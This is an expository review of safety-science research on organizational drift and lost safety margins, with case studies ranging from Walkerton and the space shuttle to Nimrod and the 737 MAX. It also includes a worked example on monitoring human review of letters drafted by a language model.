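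The Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel offers another challenge to the idea of drift. He calls the traditional view, in which safety means the absence of accidents, Safety-I. His alternative, Safety-II, defines safety as "the ability to succeed under expected and unexpected conditions alike." People constantly adjust their work to the conditions they find, and Hollnagel thinks this is usually why things go right. If so, finding that workers departed from procedure before an accident means little, because they had probably done the same on hundreds of uneventful days.

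That is a fair warning against blaming any single adjustment, but drift is the combined effect of many. A plant's staff can make a hundred adjustments that each succeed while the margin shrinks, and Rasmussen's analysis of layered defenses predicts such a long run of good results. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, again separates safety from reliability, and counting things that went right comes closer to measuring reliability. Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, found no peer-reviewed evidence on whether any of the propositions of Safety-II and related approaches are valid.

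Rae and colleagues extend that complaint to nearly everyone in the field. They write that systematic reviews keep finding many publications on each safety theory but very few evaluations of whether acting on it helps, and that most of those evaluations are poorly done. They borrow a standard from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that a line of research makes progress only if its newer theories predict something unexpected and at least some of those predictions come true. They judge that Leveson's STAMP made no theoretical progress by that standard between 2004 and 2020. They also know of no case where STAMP and Hollnagel's method of analysis make different, testable predictions. They make the same criticisms of normal accident theory, high-reliability research and Safety-II.

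Drift theory has one striking prediction to its credit, Vaughan's 1996 warning that budget pressure could lead NASA to another disaster. But she gave no date or probability, and nobody has kept a list of similar warnings that were not followed by a disaster.

### Testing Rasmussen's framework on Walkerton

The engineer Kim Vicente and a colleague tried to test Rasmussen's framework using the public inquiry's 700-page report on Walkerton. The framework predicts that an accident will have causes at every level, from equipment up to government. It also predicts that pressure to save money and effort will have long been weakening the defenses, and that the people involved will have lacked the feedback to see this.

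They found close agreement. The report described causes at every level, from the water system to the provincial budget. Some of the forces behind the outbreak went back 20 years, and little information about their effect on safety had reached the people who might have acted.

The agreement is weaker on migration, the part of the theory that matters most here. The operators falsified their records almost from the beginning, and a bad practice that stays the same for two decades is not migration toward a boundary. The utility also had no competitors. The provincial cuts of the 1990s fit the idea of migration better.

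It is also hard to imagine an inquiry report that would have contradicted the framework. Few large accidents have causes at only one level, and a 700-page inquiry is especially likely to find causes at several. If the province had not cut its budget, a supporter of the framework could have pointed to the operators' wish to save effort instead. And since the framework allows for defenses to decay for years without an accident, an underfunded town with clean water would not count against it either.

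Woo and Vicente (2003), in *Sociotechnical systems, risk management, and public health*, compared Walkerton with North Battleford in Saskatchewan, where the parasite *Cryptosporidium* contaminated the drinking water in 2001. They again found causes interacting across all levels. The framework can therefore describe more than one outbreak, but both towns come from the small group where something went wrong. Ontario's cuts to its environment ministry affected oversight of waterworks across the province, so comparing Walkerton with other Ontario towns could show whether their safety margins had also shrunk and, if so, what protected them.

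### What the research on normalization rests on

*A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (2023) collected the academic work on Vaughan's concept in high-risk industries. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021, found 147 papers after removing duplicates, and kept 33. They left out papers that discussed only the space shuttle. The table groups the 33 papers by the kind of evidence the review lists for each.

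| Evidence | Papers |
|---|---|
| Case studies, or analyses of accidents, incidents and legal claims | 14 |
| Conceptual articles | 13 |
| Observation of, or interviews with, people in the industry | 4 |
| Reviews of other literature | 2 |

Of the 33 papers Sedlar and colleagues reviewed, 27 either started from particular cases, mostly ones where something had gone wrong, or discussed the idea in general terms. The review lists no study that chose a group of organizations in advance and measured whether their margins shrank. Because Sedlar and colleagues searched for papers that used the vocabulary of normalization, they were also unlikely to find workplaces where someone noticed a shortcut and stopped it.

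The reviewers did not grade the papers for quality, because the usual grading tools do not suit conceptual articles and case studies. Their counts therefore show what authors chose to write about. For example, production pressure comes up in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers, but nearly every hospital is short of time, including those with good safety records. The reviewers call their model of the process preliminary and hope others will check it against primary data.

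The most useful of the 33 for this question is probably a study of train drivers by Naweed and colleagues, who combined observation, interviews and simulated scenarios with 28 participants. Drivers under pressure to run on time had come to interpret signals in a way that let them go faster. On some journeys they routinely drove past one caution signal after another without seeing a clear one, which made it more likely that a train would pass a stop signal. This is evidence of something like drift in ordinary work, though the study did not measure how fast practice had changed.

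The skeptics can also find support in this literature. One conceptual paper on the oil and gas industry concedes that shortcuts rarely lead to serious process safety problems and often help the company meet its targets.

### How much a run of successes proves

All these accounts of drift assume that people draw too much comfort from past success. Some comfort is reasonable, and a simple calculation shows how much. Suppose an engineer thinks a rocket's chance of failure is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 25 per flight, and gives the two possibilities equal odds at first. After *n* flights without a failure, the probability that the worse figure is the true one is

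P = 0.96ⁿ / (0.96ⁿ + 0.999ⁿ)

The last column of the table combines both possibilities into one estimate for the next flight.

| Successful flights | Probability that the true risk is 1 in 25 | Estimated risk on the next flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 in 49 |
| 10 | 40% | 1 in 60 |
| 24 | 28% | 1 in 85 |
| 50 | 12% | 1 in 176 |
| 100 | 2% | 1 in 583 |

The shuttle had flown 24 times before the *Challenger* launch. After those successes, the engineer should be somewhat more confident in the rocket, but there is still about a 28 percent probability that its failure rate is 1 in 25 flights. It would take 74 successes in a row to bring that probability below 5 percent.

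The calculation treats every flight as the same test. If managers had cut the margin after the 18th flight, only the last six would have tested the rocket in its new condition. If the engineer counted only those six, the probability of the worse figure would be 44 percent instead of 28. Under drift, the margin shrinks a little each time, so nearly every past flight succeeded with more margin than the next one will have. The same caution applies to Roberts's definition of high reliability. Ten thousand chances to fail without a failure would make a risk above about 1 in 3,300 unlikely, but only if conditions had stayed the same throughout.

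A count of safe returns also leaves out the results of hardware inspections. According to Sedlar and colleagues, the shuttle's O-rings had eroded on 14 of the 24 earlier missions. If a rocket with the worse failure rate showed such damage on 60 percent of its flights, and one with the better rate on 30 percent, 14 damaged flights out of 24 would raise the probability of the worse failure rate from 28 percent to about 96. The 60 and 30 percent figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them, but on these assumptions the damage is stronger evidence than all 24 successes.

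### How people interpret a near miss

Experiments suggest that people often treat near misses as successes. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines a near miss as an event in which chance helped to prevent a failure. Dillon and Tinsley asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants gave the lucky manager ratings similar to the successful one's.

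In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether near misses affect decisions. They gave two groups the same data about failures, but only one group also received a paragraph about near misses. That group tended to choose the riskier option. Its members felt safer, although the statistical risk was the same for both groups.

Interpreting the event differently can reverse the effect. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that had not happened, and less when they saw it as one that had almost happened. The first interpretation seems to be the usual one. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses* calls the research "unequivocal" in showing that people more often find near misses reassuring than alarming, and suggests that safety professionals are almost the only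 people who routinely treat them as warnings.

Unlike the accident studies, these experiments had a comparison group that differed only in what it was told. They are good evidence that near misses can make people bolder. But participants read about imaginary situations, alone and for a short time. In a real organization, colleagues argue with one another, and procedures may require them to investigate damage. The experiments cannot show whether people would remain bolder despite those checks, or whether their boldness would reduce a plant's safety margin over several years.

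The shuttle program offers some evidence from real work. Dillon and other colleagues charted the anomalies that NASA reported on each mission. According to Sedlar and colleagues, the charts show that reports became less frequent as missions accumulated before each of the two disasters. Dillon's group suggests that staff had stopped reporting problems they now considered normal. The decline could also mean that engineers had fixed the problems, and the trend alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

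The history of the insulating foam on the shuttle's fuel tank favors the first explanation, at least for that part. Foam had come off on at least 30 missions. A few months before *Columbia*'s last flight, NASA downgraded the problem from an in-flight anomaly to an "action item." In 2003 a piece of foam punctured *Columbia*'s wing, and the damage destroyed the shuttle during re-entry.

### A study that could settle the question

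There is good evidence that people grow more confident after success and adapt their work to save time. The evidence that safety margins shrink on average as a result is much weaker. To test this, researchers would need to choose organizations before anything had gone wrong and follow all of them, including those that stayed safe.

Accidents would be a poor outcome to count because they are rare. Suppose researchers followed 200 plants for ten years, half of them under heavy cost pressure, and plants without such pressure averaged one accident per 1,000 years of operation. Even if pressure tripled the risk, the expected totals would be three accidents in the plants under pressure and one in the others, a difference that chance could easily produce. The researchers would do better to measure the safety margin itself every year in units suited to the work, such as the wear on a part compared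 with the wear at which it fails.

They would also have to account for how companies choose where to cut budgets, since the choice isn't random. Headquarters might cut most at plants that were already badly run, which would make the cuts look more harmful than they were. A company planning the same cut at many similar sites could make it first at some of them, chosen at random, and at the rest two years later. During those two years, the remaining sites would show what happens to the margin without the cut.

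Researchers would then have to state how the rival theories' predictions differ before seeing the results. Rasmussen's theory implies that margins will fall at most sites under pressure, and faster where the pressure is greater, even if nobody orders a change in how people work. Under Leveson's, the danger is mainly at sites where something changed and nobody revised the controls. High-reliability researchers would expect sites with the habits they describe to keep their margins. If none of these theories is right and margins change at random, as in the coin toss, about as many will grow as shrink.

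Airlines have had to report jackscrew measurements to Boeing since Flight 261, and these may already provide some of the data for a smaller study. The reports should cover aircraft that never had an accident as well as those that came close, and researchers could compare them with the dates when each airline changed its maintenance.

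## Can the loss of margin be measured before an accident?

The margin left on a worn jackscrew can be measured, although nobody was required to keep the measurements before Flight 261. Most work has no comparable measure, so managers usually count accidents, or count smaller incidents hoping that these will help predict accidents.

### Why accident counts are too slow

Suppose engineers have verified that a service causes one serious event per million hours of operation. It runs for 100,000 hours a month, so the operator expects an event every ten months. Then practice drifts and the true rate doubles.

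If events happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. Where the expected number is μ, the chance of exactly *k* events is

P(k) = μᵏe^(−μ) / k!

The operator has to decide how many events should raise an alarm. A common compromise is a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and about an 80 percent chance of detecting the doubling. To get both, the operator must wait 100 months, long enough to expect about ten events at the old rate, and set the alarm at 16 events. The table shows what happens if the operator checks sooner.

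| Months of data | Events expected at the old rate | Events that raise an alarm | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.2 | 4 | 3.4% | 22% |
| 36 | 3.6 | 8 | 3.1% | 43% |
| 60 | 6 | 11 | 4.3% | 65% |
| 100 | 10 | 16 | 4.9% | 84% |

Even at the doubled rate, the service has a 9 percent chance of having no events in its first year. The table also assumes that the rate doubles at once, which makes the increase easier to detect. If the rate climbed steadily and reached double only at month 100, the expected total would be 15 events, and the chance of an alarm would be 43 percent.

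Injury rates have the same weakness, though injuries are much more common than disasters. American companies report a Total Recordable Incident Rate (TRIR), the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours of work. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) analyzed 17 years of data in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* and concluded that recordable injuries occur almost entirely at random. They estimated that a company needs at least 300 million hours of work to state its TRIR to one meaningful decimal place, according to the construction magazine ENR.

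At a rate of 1.0 injury per 200,000 hours worked, 300 million hours would produce about 1,500 injuries. In 19 cases out of 20, chance alone would move that total by no more than about 76 either way, so the measured rate would fall between 0.95 and 1.05. A company with 1,000 full-time employees would need about 150 years to work 300 million hours.

A more frequent warning sign would shorten the test. If a precursor happened 1,000 times as often as the serious event, the operator would expect ten of them in three days and could run the same test by the end of the week. But this works only if the precursor becomes twice as frequent when the risk doubles. Even then, if staff began to report only half of the precursors they saw, the monthly count would not change.

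### Do incident reports foreshadow accidents?

Dekker thinks that in very safe systems, such as Western commercial aviation, "incidents do not precede accidents. Normal work does." He quotes the French researcher René Amalberti, who argued in 2001 that accidents in such systems usually happen without any serious breakdown or error beforehand. Several factors combine, none of which could have caused even a serious incident by itself.

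Dekker adds that what counts as an incident changes as practice changes. At Alaska Airlines, a wear check after 9,000 flight hours would have been 4,000 hours late in 1985, but early by 1996. He therefore does not expect a better reporting culture to help, even where people do not fear punishment.

These are separate problems. If Amalberti is right, each factor looks harmless by any standard, and only someone who sees the combination could recognize the danger. In Dekker's example, the late check would still look alarming by the 1985 standard, so a company could catch it by keeping that standard on file.

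Some studies have found that reported incidents and deaths move in opposite directions. *Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (Dekker and Pitzer, 2015) cites research on Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991, in which the correlation between incident rates and fatalities was −0.82. It also cites a finding that passengers are more likely to die on airlines that report fewer incidents. A correlation as strong as the Finnish one would make incident reports very informative, but fewer incidents would indicate a higher risk of death, the opposite of what managers usually infer. A likely explanation is that the counts partly measure willingness to report.

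The best evidence that less severe incidents can predict deaths comes from mining. In *Lagging or leading?* (2020), Yorio, Haas and colleagues followed 24,910 American mines from 2006 to 2017 and compared each year's injuries and near misses with fatal events at the same mine the following year. After adjusting for hours worked, they found that each additional near miss was associated with about 3 percent higher odds of a fatal event. Each additional injury that led to lost working days was associated with 2 percent higher odds, and permanently disabling injuries showed no significant association. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) also reports, with caveats, that less severe incidents at American mines can predict deaths the following year.

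The association between near misses and fatal events is weak. There were 413 fatal events in roughly 180,000 mine-years, or about one every 430 years at an average mine. Ten extra near misses would change that to about one every 320 years, but the average mine reported less than one near miss per decade. Hours worked predicted fatal events better than any incident count did. Large mines have more near misses and more fatal events, so if the adjustment for hours was imperfect, some of the 3 percent increase may reflect size.

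Yorio and colleagues also found that in the year after a fatal event, mines reported 67 percent more near misses, while their injuries did not increase significantly. People had probably become more alert. A manager who sees only the total number of reports therefore can't tell whether a rise is good or bad news.

Whether the loss of margin can be measured before an accident depends largely on which events are counted. Yorio and colleagues cite an analysis of 23,000 serious incidents, which found that minor events are informative about major ones only when both involve the same type of hazard, so a count of sprained ankles does not indicate the chance of an explosion. After 15 people died at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the US Chemical Safety Board warned that injury rates do not effectively predict catastrophe.

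The near misses in the mining study were mostly serious physical events that mines have to report, such as roof falls, unplanned explosions and hoist failures. A workforce can't easily come to see a roof fall as normal work. Mining is also more dangerous than the systems Amalberti was writing about, so the study doesn't refute him. The study does suggest that counts of well-defined events from the same hazard as the feared accident give some warning. Totals of whatever people choose to report are much harder to defend as a warning sign.

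### Indicators built from operating assumptions

Leveson (2013), in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Leading Indicators in the Petrochemical Industry*, agrees that decades of searching for general-purpose indicators have brought little progress. NASA was collecting 600 measurements a month on the shuttle just before it lost *Columbia*, and none of them was useful in predicting the loss. She also sees no point in asking staff to watch for weak signals, because before an accident these look like noise.

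Her alternative, which she later applied to the Moerdijk catalyst, is to monitor the operating assumptions of a particular system for signs that any has failed or become dangerously weak. This deals with Dekker's moving definition, since an assumption written down at the design stage stays the same when practice changes. If Alaska had recorded the manufacturer's original recommendation of 300 to 350 hours between lubrications as an assumption, the 2,550-hour interval would have violated it, no matter who approved the change.

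The work starts with a list of the assumptions behind a system's design. In their handbook on Leveson's method of hazard analysis, Leveson and Thomas (2018) take examples from TCAS, the device that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its designers assumed that commercial aircraft fly at no more than 600 knots, so two of them approach each other at no more than 1,200 knots. They also assumed that traffic would never exceed 24 aircraft within five nautical miles in the 20 years after 1990, and that every aircraft carries a working transponder, because TCAS cannot display aircraft without one. Analysts can find such assumptions in the design goals, the hazard analysis, the expected behavior of operators and the known limitations of the equipment.

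Analysts then judge how vulnerable each assumption is by asking whether it could plausibly fail during the system's life, without estimating the probability. Leveson took this idea from assumption-based planning, which the RAND Corporation developed for the US Army. She avoids probabilities because people often have no scientific basis for them, and because investigators commonly find after accidents that somebody had identified the hazard and dismissed it as too unlikely. The drawback is the effort required, since almost anything could plausibly fail and the list may become very long.

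The designers first try to keep each vulnerable assumption true, for instance with an interlock that makes the unsafe action impossible. They also prepare for the assumption to prove false. Some checks can run continually on recorded flight data, and others need periodic audits or surveys. An assumption that only a particular event could invalidate needs checking only when that event happens. Leveson calls such events signposts. A decision to let aircraft fly closer together would be a signpost for TCAS.

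The response to a failed check has to be planned in advance, because people tend to play down warnings that conflict with their other goals, and an agreed plan leaves them less room to do so. At Bhopal, an audit two years before the disaster had found many safety devices inoperable or inadequate, and the company did not make sure they were fixed. Each entry in Leveson and Thomas's system therefore records the assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what will be done if it proves false. They suggest that an independent group may need to do the checking, since project managers are under pressure to deliver.

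The midair collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 shows what an inspector might have found with such a list. TCAS told one crew to climb while the controller told it to descend, and the crew obeyed the controller. The designers had assumed that pilots would follow TCAS in such a conflict, that airlines would train them to do so, and that two controllers would be on duty. But the control center had left one controller alone at night for some time. The airline had also gone a long time without giving the training, and apparently nobody was responsible for checking. An inspector could have learned both facts from a duty roster and a training syllabus.

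There is little evidence yet that the method can detect a loss of margin before an accident. Ioannis Dokas tried a related procedure at a drinking water plant and identified 43 warning signs, six of which the staff were already using. Managers and staff thought 14 of the 43 were important enough to add to the plant's safety system, but their opinion doesn't show that any of the signs would precede an accident. Leveson ended her 2013 paper by proposing a test of whether her approach is feasible on a realistic system and, if so, whether it is useful.

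The list of indicators can also drift. Leveson recommends revising it periodically based on experience, which is sensible, but NASA's engineers also relied on experience when they revised their standard for O-ring damage. A company would therefore have to keep the original entries and record the reason for every change.

### Working through one assumption about an AI system

The same steps apply to a common assumption about AI, that a reviewer reads each output before anyone uses it. Suppose an insurance company uses a language model to draft letters to customers. In trials, one draft in 50 contained a serious error, and reviewers caught 90 percent of these, so one letter in 500 went out with a serious error. The numbers in this example are invented.

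This assumption could plausibly fail, because reviewers who have seen hundreds of good drafts may start to skim. Researchers have tried to measure such changes among users of AI. If the reviewers caught only 80 percent of the errors instead of 90, twice as many bad letters would go out, even though the model had not changed.

The company can record how long each draft stays open. A 300-word letter takes more than a minute to read, so a reviewer who approves it after ten seconds has not read it all. A long interval is weaker evidence of reading, since the reviewer may have been on the phone.

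Planting errors is a better test than counting serious events, because the company learns in a month what the count would take years to show. Each month someone outside the team inserts 100 known errors into drafts, and the software blocks those letters from being sent. Reviewers working at the trial standard would miss about ten. An alarm set at 16 or more misses has about a 4 percent chance of being triggered falsely and about an 87 percent chance of detecting a doubled miss rate.

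| Check | When | Sign of trouble | Response agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time each draft stays open | Every draft | More than 5% approved too fast to have been read | Cut the daily quota and find out why |
| Planted errors | 100 a month | 16 or more missed | A second person reads every letter until the team passes again |
| Staffing and workload | Before any cut in staff, higher quota or new type of letter | Less reading time per letter than in the trials | Postpone the change or repeat the trials |

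Planted errors have to resemble real ones. If they are easier to spot, or if reviewers learn to recognize them, the team will keep passing the test while missing real errors.

### Tracking movement toward a limit in software

*Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems* (Krasnovsky, 2026) proposes a continuous software monitor that measures how the software's activity has moved and how far it is from limits that engineers have declared. The monitor doesn't measure the pressures that Rasmussen described.

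The main example is retrying. When a request to another program fails, the software can send it again, which may rescue the request but adds work. Let F be the number of first attempts in a ten-second window and R the number of repeats. The retry fraction is r = R / (F + R). If engineers set a limit ρ, the margin is m = ρ − r, and any change in it is

Δm = Δρ − Δr

The monitor therefore records whether the margin changed because the software behaved differently or because somebody moved the limit. With 100 first attempts and 20 repeats, r is 16.7 percent. If engineers relaxed the limit from 20 to 50 percent, the margin would grow from 3.3 to 33.3 percentage points without making anything safer. Similarly, when the Bhopal plant turned off its refrigeration unit, it also raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm, and so lost its early warning.

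To follow several kinds of activity at once, Krasnovsky converts the counts into shares of the total, written *x*, and then into coordinates based on the logarithms of their ratios:

z = V log x

V is a fixed matrix that turns D shares into D − 1 independent coordinates. On this scale, an increase from 1 to 2 repeats per 100 first attempts is as large a movement as one from 10 to 20. The monitor takes the latest movement, *v*, and extends it in a straight line from the present position:

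z(s) = z + s × v / ‖v‖

It then reports which limit the line would cross first and the distance *s* to that crossing. The equation does not include how fast the software will keep moving, so *s* does not give the time until the crossing.

A single reading does not show whether a system is moving toward its limit or away from it. In two of Krasnovsky's test runs, the retry fraction for one group of requests was 16.7 percent, under a limit of 50 percent, but it had just fallen to that level in one run and just risen to it in the other. When Krasnovsky reassessed the rising run with a limit of 20 percent, the distance to crossing the limit fell from 1.394 to 0.193.

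The tests so far are small. Krasnovsky recorded eight runs of a demonstration program, each lasting about three minutes, with scripted faults and changes to the program's components. A monitor that kept its original list of components was correct in 80 of the 129 cases where it could give an assessment, while one that updated the list was correct in all 304 of its cases. But a plain retry fraction that used the updated list did equally well, so in this test the benefit came from updating the list, not from the geometry.

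The geometry may have helped in a separate experiment on gradual shifts in processor use. The logarithmic version detected the shift earlier than the version based on raw shares in 207 of 250 comparisons, and the average lead was about 50 seconds. It also raised nine false alarms, compared with six for the raw-share version. With a stricter threshold that made the number of false alarms equal, the lead fell to about 39 seconds.

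Nobody has yet shown that crossing one of these limits leads to a service failure, or that the projected movements occur. Krasnovsky acknowledges this and plans to test both. For now, the monitor measures the distance to what Rasmussen called the perceived boundary, and engineers still have to locate the real one.

### When an indicator becomes a target

Any of these measurements can become unreliable once someone's pay depends on it. Dekker and Pitzer describe companies where injury statistics determine bonuses, contracts and promotions, so manipulating the statistics becomes a logical response. In their most extreme example, a contractor flew the bodies of dead workers back to its home country. The GAO reviewed American incentive programs and found little research on whether they affect injury reporting. Experts told it that post-incident drug tests and rewards for low injury rates may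 discourage workers from reporting.

Good safety figures can make managers overconfident. The *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig had gone six years without a recorded incident or injury before the 2010 blowout of the Macondo well killed 11 people.

At the insurance company, if drafts had to stay open for a minute, reviewers would learn to open several at once. A manager who chose the planted errors could choose obvious ones. Removing bonuses would not remove the temptation to manipulate the results, because a team that misses 16 errors has to pay for a second reader, which gives its manager a reason to want 15. This is a strong argument for Leveson's independent group, provided that the group's budget doesn't depend on the team it checks.

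### How to tell whether an indicator predicts accidents

Researchers would have to choose the indicator, the alarm level, the type of accident and the delay between warning and accident before they saw the outcomes. Yorio and colleagues point out that different delays may produce associations in opposite directions, so anyone free to choose the delay afterwards could probably find one that fits.

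The number of accidents needed to test an indicator is large for one company but manageable for an industry. Suppose an indicator flags a fifth of all sites, and those sites have three times the accident rate of the others. They should have about 43 percent of the accidents, compared with 20 percent if the indicator were worthless. With 25 accidents, researchers could accept the indicator if nine or more happened at flagged sites. A worthless indicator would pass that test 4.7 percent of the time, and the good one 81 percent. American mines had 25 fatal events about every nine months between 2006 and 2017.

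The indicator should also predict accidents better than simple, readily available data such as hours worked. Otherwise it may only be identifying the largest sites.

If managers respond to every alarm and the response works, the flagged sites will have no more accidents than the rest, and even a good indicator will look useless. Researchers could avoid this by recording an experimental indicator for a year or two without showing it to the managers, though they could hardly justify withholding evidence of an obvious danger. They could also give the results to some sites, chosen at random, before the others.

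A company that can't wait for accidents can count the errors that get past review. The insurer could reread 5,000 letters it has already sent. About ten would contain a serious error if reviewers were still meeting the trial standard, and about 20 would if their miss rate had doubled. If serious errors were more common in letters from periods when reviewers missed more planted errors, the company would have good reason to trust the planted errors as a measure of its margin.

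## Can designed controls keep the margin, or only slow its loss?

The insurer's planted errors are a safety control that its managers can come to neglect for the same reasons that reviewers start to skim. They may plant fewer errors in a busy month, or stop devising new ones because the team always passes.

Leveson thinks good design can prevent the loss of safety margins. In *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (2004), she proposes modeling how people will adapt, so that managers can detect a loss of safety before a catastrophe. She also denies that safety has to compete with output. In her later criticism of Hollnagel, she argues that preventing accidents usually raises productivity, because operators who don't fear causing a tragedy can concentrate on efficiency.

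Rasmussen expected the struggle against pressure to cut cost and effort never to end. Dekker doubts that controls can escape the same pressure and puts more trust in an organization's ability to notice how it is changing and recover. Leveson also wants resilience, but says designers must build it into the whole system instead of relying on operators to supply it.

### NASA's safety office after *Challenger*

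The commission on *Challenger* told NASA to create a safety office that was independent of the programs it checked and had direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA opened a headquarters safety office in July 1986. In 2003 the agency lost *Columbia* and another seven astronauts, and investigators examined what the reform had achieved.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the office never got the authority or independence that the commission asked for. Each space flight center kept its own safety staff, who reported to the center's director. Most of their funding came from the activities they oversaw. Government auditors objected to this in 1990, but NASA left the arrangement in place.

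Other checks existed but shrank. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle program lost 40 percent of its purchasing power in about a decade. In 1996 NASA began moving shuttle operations to a single contractor. NASA replaced much of its direct inspection with reviews of the contractor's work and cut mandatory inspection points by more than half. Experienced engineers changed jobs, and less experienced ones took over the monitoring.

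An outside safety panel reviewed the new contract that November and found no unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another team warned that the shuttle program was using past success to justify more risk. In 2002, when the program was already deciding for itself how much safety oversight it needed, a task force proposed giving an independent safety group one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch.

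NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. But after foam struck *Columbia*'s wing, program leaders decided the strike was a maintenance matter long before anyone had analyzed it, and they did not authorize images of the damage.

*Columbia* is only a partial test of the commission's remedy because NASA never fully adopted it. The funding flaw dates from 1986, when NASA had just lost a crew and had strong reason to get the reform right, so later budget pressure cannot be the whole explanation. The loss of inspectors and in-house expertise is better evidence of decay than the funding flaw.

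### A control that seems to have lasted

For comparison, the board looked at the US Navy's submarine programs. The Navy started SUBSAFE, a program to prevent flooding, two months after the *Thresher* sank in 1963. A separate organization verifies that each submarine meets the requirements, and project managers cannot relax a requirement without approval from outside the project. The Navy lost the *Scorpion* in 1968, but it had not been SUBSAFE-certified.

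A related program, Naval Reactors, had accumulated 5,500 reactor years without a reactor accident. If conditions had stayed the same throughout, an accident rate above about one per 1,800 reactor years would be unlikely. The program records the reason for every technical requirement, and its director serves at least eight years. When nobody dissents from a decision, managers must examine it critically themselves.

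The board chose these programs because they had succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate how often such designs work. The board described SUBSAFE as relatively immune to budget pressure, which supports Leveson's view that an organization can shield its controllers from the pressures on everyone else. But someone with power over the budget has to keep protecting them.

### Simulating an independent authority

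The board concluded that an independent technical authority should decide on NASA's technical requirements and any waivers. NASA set one up and gave its senior engineers, called technical warrant holders, their own budget and chain of command. The warrant holders relied on "trusted agents," who also worked for the projects under review. NASA asked Leveson's group at MIT how to tell whether the arrangement was working.

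In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (2005), Dulac, Leveson and colleagues identified 250 risks to the authority, such as approving something unsafe or blocking so many safe decisions that it lost support. They then linked nine smaller models of such things as the launch rate, safety staffing, aging shuttles and managers' sense of success. They ran the combined model 200 times, randomly varying the settings for the authority by up to 30 percent.

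The authority succeeded in more than 75 percent of runs. Its effectiveness rose quickly, then declined as people came to see safety as a solved problem and moved resources elsewhere. The decline leveled off while risk was still low. In a typical successful run, a serious incident or accident came only around month 850 (about 70 years), when aging equipment had become hard to manage.

In the other runs, the authority was short of some combination of money, staff and support, and it collapsed after a promising start. As incidents increased, its engineers had more to investigate. At first they kept up by working faster, but beyond a certain load they cut corners, their fixes became less effective and the backlog grew. Accidents eventually brought more money for safety. By then the warrant holders had lost too much credibility to use it well, and staff issued many waivers to keep the shuttle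 flying.

In the model, waivers accumulated only once risk was already rising fast, so they were a late warning. The number of open investigations rose earlier, but it would mislead managers if staff had stopped reporting problems. Dulac and colleagues also suggest tracking whether the authority can still recruit the best engineers, because employees know which jobs carry prestige.

In an earlier version of the model, risk hardly changed as NASA handed more work to contractors, until NASA could no longer oversee and integrate that work. Risk then rose steeply. A manager who expanded contracting in steps and checked the results each time would have seen nothing wrong until near that point.

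The 75 percent depends on the settings the MIT group chose and on a model it built from interviews, accident reports and its own experience of NASA, so it is not an estimate of NASA's chances. The simulation is more useful for showing that the same organizational design can last for decades or fail early, depending on its resources. Dulac and colleagues also found a weakness in the real design, which protected the warrant holders from budget and schedule pressure but not the trusted agents who supplied their information.

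### The Nimrod safety case

Britain's armed forces tried a different control, the safety case. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refueling and reached a very hot pipe. Design changes between about 1969 and 1989 had created the layout of pipes and fuel system that made this possible.

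The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of Nimrod XV230. Its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes a safety case drawn up between 2001 and 2005 in which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified." The fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft was in both groups. A Ministry of Defence team later rated it "tolerable." The independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

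Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Meanwhile, the ministry was trying to cut logistics costs by 20 percent in five years. A 1998 report had warned of the conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands on an old aircraft.

Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the Nimrod inquiry, said in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that nobody at the aircraft's home base had helped write its safety case and very few people there knew it existed. He found that military safety cases often described an old aircraft as its designers had intended it, ignoring its age and condition. The documents then sat on shelves, sometimes in places that front-line staff could not easily reach.

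Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases. He proposed calling them "risk cases," making them much shorter, and giving maintainers and operators a major part in writing and updating them.

The Nimrod safety case supports Dekker's point that a control can be shaped by the beliefs it is meant to test, though it was poor from the start and so doesn't show a good control decaying. The analysts had listed the fatal hazard, and a more elaborate document would probably not have helped. They needed someone with the time and authority to refuse to sign until they had dealt with the hazard.

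### Delegated oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX

US aviation law lets the FAA delegate some of its certification work to a manufacturer's own employees. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, flight-control software called MCAS had pushed the nose down in response to readings from a single faulty sensor.

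The Transportation Department's inspector general found in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The agency's guidance also did not adequately address adding new technology to existing models, and the 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft first certified in 1967.

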